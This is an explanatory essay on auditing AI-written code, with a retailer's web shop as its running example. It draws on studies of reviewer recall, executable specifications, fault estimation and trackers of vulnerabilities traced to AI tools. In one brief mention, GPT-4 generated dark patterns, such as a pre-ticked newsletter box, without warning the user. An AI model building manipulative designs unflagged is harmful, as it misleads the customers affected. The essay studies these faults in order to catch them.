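Switching to another developer's model for review is easy, and the evidence suggests it helps somewhat, but it can also create new false alarms. In Song's study, about 9% of the other models' false alarms apparently came from gaps in their knowledge, mostly because the reviewer treated a real feature or tool as nonexistent.

An earlier study by Nogueira and colleagues found that seven models differed substantially in the compilation and runtime errors they made. That seems encouraging, but the study left out wrong outputs, where a second reviewer would be most useful.

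A tool that isn't a language model can be a better second check than another AI reviewer, even if it misses far more errors on average. In the opening example, one review leaves 4.5 errors on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones. If the auditor adds a second AI reviewer with the same miss rates, and the two fail independently within each group, about 30 errors remain. If she instead adds a tool that misses 90% of errors on easy tasks but only 40% on hard ones, about 21 remain, even though the tool's average miss rate is 85% and the AI reviewer's is 16%.

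*Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) gives the general form of this result. How well a combination works depends on how good each technique is and on the dependence between them. An auditor who ranks tools by their separate recall could therefore choose the wrong pair.

CodeQL and Semgrep come from different makers but mostly caught the same vulnerable programs in Firouzi and Ghafari's samples, so using a different product isn't enough here either. IBM's rule-based checker for COBOL is closer to what Littlewood and Miller had in mind, because its developers built it from faults that AI judges had missed. The retailer's auditor could do the same on a small scale. When an attack or a customer reveals a fault that the AI reviewer passed, she can write a rule or test for that kind of fault and run it on every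 later version.

### Checking code against something outside it

Without a specification, a reviewer has to infer from the code what the code should do. Zietsman (2026) argues that this makes the review circular. A model from another developer may make different mistakes, but it still lacks information about what the customer wanted. Zietsman proposes an executable specification as the quality gate for AI-written code. This is a set of concrete examples with required results that the software runs automatically. For the shop, one example might be that a customer who requests another customer's order gets an error page.

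Zietsman tested the argument with three small sets of planted bugs. Claude caught all five textbook bugs, such as a faulty leap-year rule, in every attempt. The five bugs in the second set broke rules specific to particular trades. Claude always caught three of them, caught a fourth in four of five attempts, and never caught the fifth, which used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between two known points. In an earlier version of this set, comments in the code stated the rules, so Zietsman removed the comments and reran the test.

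Four tools reviewed the third set. One of them, Amazon Q, runs on a Claude model. The table shows how many times each tool found the bug in five attempts.

| Rule the code broke | Claude | OpenAI Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the "gas day" in energy trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Codes allowed as a patient's main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
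| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Claude and Codex come from different developers but missed the same two bugs every time, so pairing them would not have caught either one. Adding Gemini would have caught the first, in which the code swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Claude stated the swapped values as the official rule in all five reviews. No tool caught the second bug, which broke the rule that codes for external causes of injury can't be a patient's main diagnosis.

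The executable specifications caught every bug, but this is weak evidence of how well specifications work in general, because Zietsman wrote them for the planted bugs. A real team doesn't know in advance which examples it will need. The narrower, useful result is that adding reviewers doesn't help when none of them knows a rule, and someone who does know it has to write it down.

Song's results seem to contradict this. Each outside model reviewed the artifacts both with and without the request that had produced them. Recall was 38.4% with the request and 39.8% without it for GPT-5.4, 24.9% and 29.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 20.0% and 23.9% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Song suggests that a reviewer without the request has to judge the artifact on its merits instead of just checking it against the requirements. But the differences are small, and Song didn't test them for significance.

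The two findings are compatible because the experiments withheld different information. Song's experiment withheld the short prompt that had asked for a tutorial or a piece of code. Many of the planted errors were false facts or contradictions, which a reviewer can detect from general knowledge or from the text itself. Zietsman's reviewers lacked the one rule that the code violated. Also, when Song's reviewers had the prompt, they had to read and apply it themselves, whereas an executable specification runs the code and compares the result with the required one.

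This suggests that the shop should divide the checking between an AI reviewer and an automatic test. The AI reviewer can look for contradictions and common coding faults without seeing the original request, and running it both with and without the request takes little extra effort. The automatic test should check that customers can see only their own orders. Someone who knows what the shop promises its customers should write that test, not the model that left out the permission check.

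Zietsman also lists defects that examples won't catch. Some involve timing or network failures that appear only under real conditions. Others concern the structure of a large program, such as a half-finished redesign, and Zietsman thinks AI reviewers are most useful there. In the last kind, the specification itself is wrong, for example because it says the shop's newsletter box should start ticked. The coding assistant may not flag this, since GPT-4 gave no warning about the dark patterns it produced for Krauß and colleagues.

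## Estimating the harms that every check missed

The checks give the retailer a list of faults to fix, but before she opens the shop she also needs a rough estimate of how many faults they missed. She can base it on how many known faults the checks find, or on how much two reviewers' findings overlap. After release, she can learn more from the faults that customers, attackers and researchers find.

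### Planting faults in a copy

The auditor makes a copy of the shop, puts faults into it, keeps a secret list of them and has a reviewer search the copy. If the reviewer reports k of the p planted faults and also f real ones, then

estimated recall = k ÷ p

estimated real faults still hidden = f × (p − k) ÷ k

Suppose the reviewer finds 15 of 20 planted faults and 12 real ones. Its estimated recall is 75%, so the shop probably had 16 real faults, four of which are still hidden.

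The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. A reviewer that finds 15 of 20 planted faults could plausibly have a true recall of 53% to 89%, which would leave between one and eleven real faults undetected. Reviewers also tend to find planted faults more easily than natural ones, so the estimate of four is probably too low. If recall on the real faults is only 50%, 12 remain undetected.

The estimate covers only the kinds of fault the auditor planted. If all 20 planted faults are coding mistakes, the estimate leaves out the ticked newsletter box and the unlawful refund policy.

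### Comparing two reviewers

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, capture-recapture, works with two reviewers who search the same product separately. If they find n₁ and n₂ real faults and have s in common, then

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ s

Suppose Ann finds 60 faults, Ben finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. Ann found 40 of Ben's 50, or 80%. If she also found 80% of all the faults, the total is 60 / 0.8 = 75. The two lists together contain 70 different faults, so Ann and Ben both seem to have missed five.

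Suppose the shop really has 120 faults. If Ann's and Ben's misses were unrelated, they would have found about 25 of the same faults (60 × 50 ÷ 120), and the formula would have given the right answer. They found 40 of the same faults because both noticed the obvious ones and overlooked the subtle ones. Fifty faults are still hidden, and the estimate accounts for only five.

Two experiments described earlier show how large this error can be, because their true totals are known. Firouzi and Ghafari labelled their Python samples by hand, and Song planted the errors that Claude and GPT-5.4 looked for. The table applies the formula to both.

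| Pair | Found by either | Found by both | Estimated total | True total | Estimated hidden | Really hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL and Semgrep, per 100 samples | 23 | 12 | 24 | 39 | 1 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 | 35 | 102 | 150 | 17 | 65 |

An auditor who relied on the overlap between the two scanners' findings would conclude that they had caught nearly everything. When the checks are AI reviewers or scanners, she should treat the estimate of missed harms as a minimum.

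The estimate can also be too high. If Ann reads mostly code and Ben reads mostly policies, they will find few of the same faults, so s will be small and dividing by it will inflate the total. Both have to search the same material for the same kinds of fault. Someone also has to match their lists carefully, because counting two descriptions of one fault as two faults lowers s.

### From a published flaw back to its author

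Some hidden faults become public after release, and researchers can then trace them back to see whether an AI tool wrote them. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* does this for published security advisories. According to Vibe Security Radar's description of its method, the software works backwards:

1. It collects advisories from public databases.
2. It looks for the commit (a recorded change to a project's files) that fixed each flaw.
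3. It runs `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last changed each line, to find the commit that introduced the flaw.
4. It checks that commit for marks of an AI tool, such as a bot's email address or a line naming the tool as co-author.
5. A language model studies the flaw and judges whether the marked commit really caused it.

By 24 March 2026, the tracker had linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI-written code, among 46,831 advisories published since May 2025. It rated 43 of them high or critical. In one, the AI assistant OpenClaw was supposed to accept messages only from approved users, but it checked their display names, which users can change, instead of their fixed IDs. An attacker could get messages accepted by copying an approved user's name.

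The tracker found signs of AI in 78 of 46,831 cases. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, explained in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the tracker found no sign of AI in the remaining cases, but they aren't necessarily human-written. The resulting figure of 0.2% therefore shouldn't be taken as the share of vulnerabilities that AI causes.

Tracing advisories back to AI-written commits loses cases at nearly every step. Only 24% of the advisories, about 11,200, had a fix to trace. Many AI-written commits have no mark showing that AI wrote them, or lose it when a developer edits the record. `git blame` works on lines that exist, so it has trouble with a missing permission check. The fix adds a line, and the lines around it may have a different author from the one who left out the check.

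These losses add up quickly. As a hypothetical but reasonable example, suppose advisories without a traceable fix involve AI as often as the others, half of AI-written commits are marked as such, and the model confirms 90% of the true cases. The tracker would then count 11% of the published flaws that AI introduced (0.24 × 0.5 × 0.9), so its count of 78 would imply a total of about 720.

Zhao's own estimate is similar. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, he put the real number at five to ten times the count, or roughly 400 to 700 cases in open-source software. He based this on projects like OpenClaw, which relied heavily on AI and had more than 300 advisories. His team could confirm only about 20 cases there because the developers had removed most of the marks of AI use. His estimate is an informed guess, since nobody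 knows how many of the 300 flaws came from AI.

Both estimates leave out flaws that nobody has published. VulnCheck found that only 7,349 (19.4%) of the 37,966 findings in Anthropic's record were public by November 2026. Those findings include flaws in code written by people as well as AI, but they show how many known flaws a tracker that starts from advisories would miss.

Georgia Tech SSLab's numbers almost certainly miss far more cases than they wrongly include. The lab calls them "a strict lower bound", which is slightly too strong because the model may wrongly identify an AI commit as the cause and so add a false case.

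### Why the count can't rank tools

Claude Code appears most often in the tracker. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that this is mostly because it "always leaves a signature", while the suggestions that GitHub Copilot makes as a developer types leave no trace. Suppose two tools each introduce 100 vulnerabilities, and signatures survive on 90% of the first tool's commits and 5% of the second's. The tracker would count at most 90 vulnerabilities for the first tool and 5 for the second.

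Two methods of detecting the same thing can give very different counts. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories for signs of AI agents and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code but only 843 by OpenAI's Codex. A separate collection of pull requests had 814,522 from Codex and 5,137 from Claude Code. Codex's changes usually go through pull requests, and the way developers merge them erases the agent's name from the commit record.

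Even for one tool, the number of commits researchers find depends on which marks they look for. Searching for Claude Code's bot account found 28,154 commits, 3.3% of the total that Khosravani and Mockus found by also searching commit messages.

Their figures allow a capture-recapture estimate of the commits that both searches missed. The message search found about 844,000 commits, including 78% of those under the bot account (21,971 of 28,154). If it also found 78% of all Claude Code commits, there were about 1.08 million in total, and both searches missed about 230,000. The number missed is probably higher, because a developer who wants to hide the tool will remove both of the marks that the searches look for.

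A ranking would also need to account for how much code each tool wrote and how long that code has been in use. Trends need the same adjustment. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports about 18 cases for 2025 and 56 for the first three months of 2026, 35 of them in March. Generated code may have become more dangerous, but there was also far more of it.

People and AI systems are also searching harder for flaws. Hendrix and Faler (2026) note in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) cautions that such a rise partly reflects scrutiny of projects that people had largely ignored. An increase in AI-linked cases since March would be hard to interpret for the same reason.

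Other researchers try to recognise AI-written code without marks. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a detector for *AI Code in the Wild* and ran it on the 1,000 top GitHub repositories and on more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. Georgia Tech is developing something similar. Such detectors could reveal many hidden cases, but false alarms become a problem when AI-written code is rare. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human-written changes would produce 350 false cases from 7,000 such changes, several times the tracker's total.

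Marks of AI use can mislead too. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) looks for AI agents in the commits that fix vulnerabilities and calls its results candidates. A file of instructions for an agent shows that a project was ready to use one, but not that the agent wrote the lines in question.

Researchers can avoid the bias towards published flaws by examining finished products directly. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) collected real applications, had several AI agents audit their code, removed duplicates and validated the findings. This method finds flaws that have no advisory yet, but the count leaves out any flaws the AI auditors missed.

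### What happened to 484,366 issues

Trackers of published flaws provide little information about the many small faults that never get an advisory. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, looked for such faults in 302,579 commits marked as the work of Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin. The commits came from 6,299 GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks), and the researchers analysed the Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files.

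The researchers ran static analysers on each file before and after the commit. They counted a warning as a new issue if it appeared only after the commit and was on a line the commit had changed. They then searched for the same issue in the project's latest version.

| Type of issue | Introduced | Share (%) | Commits affected | Most common example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style and structure | 432,748 | 89.3 | 25,740 | Code that catches every error indiscriminately |
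| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0 | 1,650 | Use of an undefined variable |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7 | 5,142 | File paths that outsiders may control |

The total of 484,366 is less alarming than it looks. Most of the issues make code harder to maintain and do no direct harm, although code that silently ignores every error can hide a serious one. The issues are also concentrated in 9.1% of the commits, with an average of 17.5 in each. In a manual check of 99 issues, 85 were real. (The paper also reports a recall of 100%, but the sample contained only issues that the analysers had flagged, so it couldn't reveal any misses.)

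Some of the remaining issues are the kind that an audit should catch. In a Microsoft project, Copilot wrote code that inserts a user-supplied table name into a database query, much like the search box in the retailer's shop. This possible SQL injection vulnerability stayed in the code for several weeks. In another project, Devin passed along an undefined variable in a function. The program crashed only when someone used that function, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix the bug.

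Commits by AI tools also fixed 439,817 issues of style and structure, about 7,000 more than they introduced. But they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed.

Of the 464,900 issues that Liu and colleagues could follow, 105,364 (22.7%) were still in the latest version. The share was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. The small difference suggests that issues tend to either disappear early or stay for a long time, though the older and newer commits may differ in other ways.

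The 22.7% is itself an estimate by software. The published error rates imply that, in a check of 99 cases, the software classed 45 as surviving, was right about 39 of them, and missed nine others that had survived. As with the scanner counts, the corrected figure depends on which error rates hold for the whole collection. It is about 24% if precision and recall hold, and about 16% if recall and the false-alarm rate hold.

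Deleting or rewriting a file also removes its issues, so an issue can disappear without anyone having noticed it. The scan covered commits on all branches, so some of the code may never have reached the main version. And because nearly nine in ten issues concern style and structure, the overall survival rate is a poor guide to how long security flaws last.

### The missing comparison with people

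Liu and colleagues didn't compare these commits with human-written ones. They explain that developers can use AI without leaving a mark, so unmarked commits would contain an unknown amount of AI-written code.

Without such a comparison, the study can't show that AI-written code has more issues than human code, or that its issues last longer. If people also introduce issues in 9% of their commits and leave 23% of those issues in place, a team would gain nothing by going back to writing code by hand. The study also can't show which assistant is best. Copilot introduced issues in 7.5% of its commits and Gemini in 14.8%, but developers may give them different work.

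Khosravani and Mockus did compare AI code with human code. For each bug that a person fixed, they checked whether an AI tool had made the previous change to the same file. If AI made 30% of a project's commits but only 10% of the changes that came just before a bug fix, the ratio is 0.33. Claude Code's ratio was 0.33, compared with 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider, two other coding agents. A ratio below 1 suggests that AI commits cause fewer bugs than their number would predict.

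This is evidence against the idea that AI-written code is generally much buggier, but the comparison counts only fixes by people. If developers mostly repair files that they wrote themselves and have agents repair the rest, the ratio will be below 1 even if people and agents make equally many mistakes. The human group also includes unmarked AI-written commits. A check against a more precise tracing method adds little support. The two methods agreed in 99% of 357 cases, but AI was responsible in only 1% or 2% of them, so a method that always blamed a human would have done about as well.

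*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reached a similar result for pull requests. Agents' pull requests contained slightly fewer commits that later led to bugs than people's did, and the difference was small throughout development. In Improta and colleagues' scanner results, however, AI-written code did worse than human-written code on security in Python and Java.

These results can all be right, because they measure different things. Tracing back from a fix finds only bugs that somebody noticed, so it doesn't count a missing permission check that nobody has exploited, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

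### Faults that developers blame on AI

To find faults that developers blamed on AI, Tufano and colleagues searched GitHub for commit messages such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot" and read all 914 matches. Removing duplicates and inaccessible commits left 715, but only 230 of these clearly fixed a problem in AI-written code, so counting all 715 would have roughly tripled the total. Many of the others fixed problems that an AI tool had reported.

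The commits yielded 51 types of problem. Conversations between developers and ChatGPT added 25, and interviews with 20 developers and researchers added 11, making 87 in all. Functional faults, such as a poll that sorted its options alphabetically for no reason, made up 38.8% of the cases, and code that failed to compile or run made up about a quarter. The other categories are maintainability, user interfaces, configuration, testing, performance and documentation.

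Security isn't one of the eight categories, probably because developers report what they notice, and a security flaw causes no visible trouble until someone attacks it. The source of the evidence also affects how often other faults appear. Badly chosen algorithms turned up 54 times in the conversations but only seven times in the commits, probably because developers usually rejected such code before committing it. The commits also exclude every fix whose message didn't mention AI.

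New types became rarer as the work went on. The researchers found one new type per 5.9 commits in the first batch of 100, and one per 36.1 in the last batch of 614. Capture-recapture gives a rough estimate of how many types they missed. Commits and conversations together yielded 76 types, and the interviews yielded 57, of which 46 were already among the 76. The estimated total is 94 (76 × 57 ÷ 46), seven more than the 87 they found.

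That estimate covers only types of problem that developers tend to notice and talk about. It is also probably low, because the researchers used the existing 76 labels to analyse the interviews. Still, the catalogue is a good source of realistic faults to plant, if the auditor adds security flaws, dark patterns and false statements.

### Matching checks to harms

To choose her checks, the retailer needs to know which methods find which harms. The table gives recall in percent from the studies described earlier. A range covers different tools, models or fields of research. A blank cell means those studies contain no usable figure, not that the method finds nothing.

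| Harm | Scanner | Tests | Prover | Special-purpose detector | Simulated users | AI reviewer | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common security weaknesses in short programs | 34–54 | | | | | | Firouzi and Ghafari |
| Security flaws where the task never mentions security | 18 | | | 32 | | 21 | Rahman and colleagues |
| Violations of a clear written requirement | | 81–95 | | | | 99 | *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*; Farrag |
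| Malfunctions in a web app | | | | | | 73 | *GUITAR-Bench* |
| Memory overflow | | | | | | | |
| Missing permission check | | | | | | | |
| Preselected option | | | | 59 | | | Mansur and colleagues |
| Dark patterns across several pages | | | | 74 | | | Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand |
| Invented or incorrect reference | | | | 55–97 | | | Badalova and Mayr |
| Source misreported | | | | 47–53 | | 0–60 | Zubeldia and colleagues |
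| Inconsistent numbers | | | | 80–91 | | 4–91 | Zubeldia and colleagues |
| Fact missing from a clinical note | | | | 25–37 | | 8 | Fox and colleagues |
| Unwanted charge months later | | | | | | | |

The figures come from very different tests, so small differences between rows are not meaningful. The 99% figure applies only to short programs with a clear requirement. Several detectors did well partly because they raised many false alarms.

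Two columns are empty because the studies didn't measure what share of faults a prover finds or what share of a product's traps simulated users reveal. Both methods can still be worth using, but if either finds no problems, the retailer can't use that result to estimate how many it missed.

The row for missing permission checks is blank because *ABSENTIA* reports recall only for disclosed flaws. The retailer doesn't need a general figure, since she can test every page that shows private data by requesting another customer's order.

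Where recall is low and no simple test exists, she should add a different kind of check, such as a lawyer's review of the refund policy. She can't calculate the checks' combined recall by multiplying their miss rates. That method predicts that CodeQL and Semgrep together would catch 70% of vulnerable samples, but they caught 58%. To measure combined recall, she can run every check on the same copy with planted faults and count the faults that they all miss.

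### Releasing the shop in stages

Some faults will get through anyway. In a staged release, the retailer opens the new shop to a small share of customers, watches for trouble and lets in more people if she finds none.

Suppose a hidden fault overcharges one order in 1,000, and one in ten overcharged customers complains. On average, ten customers are overcharged by the time of the first complaint, however many people use the new shop. A staged release reduces how many more are overcharged before the fault is repaired. If the shop takes 100,000 orders a week and the repair takes a week, a full release overcharges another 100 customers, while a release limited to 1% of orders overcharges one more.

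But a small stage also takes longer to reveal the fault. At 1,000 orders a week, the first complaint takes ten weeks on average, so a two-week trial has only an 18% chance of producing one. If 1,000 orders bring no complaints, the retailer can be 95% confident only that the fault affects fewer than about 3% of them.

Monitoring can shorten the wait. A script that compares every charge with the price list will find the fault after about 1,000 orders, or one week, and usually after a single overcharge. The retailer can also log each request for another customer's order and alert someone when one succeeds.

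Other harms don't produce complaints or errors. A customer who believes the refund policy will keep her broken mug without complaining. For the newsletter, the retailer could count how many people unsubscribe after the first issue, or ask a sample of buyers whether they meant to join. A stage must also last longer than the harm takes to appear. If a free membership renews after a month, a two-week trial will show no unwanted charges.

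A staged release is weakest against attackers, because their number isn't proportional to the number of customers. One attacker can find a flaw while the shop is small and wait until its database is worth stealing. The retailer therefore has to run attack tests before the first stage and should repeat them after every change.

Liu and colleagues recommend that teams keep reviewing and monitoring AI-written code after merging it, because many issues remain for months. The retailer can make this easier by keeping the marks that show which code her assistant wrote. Zhao points out in *Bad Vibes* that AI models repeat their mistakes across projects, so an attacker who finds one pattern can search for it in thousands of repositories. When a customer reports a fault, the retailer can search her own code for similar faults and add the reported one to those she plants before the next release.
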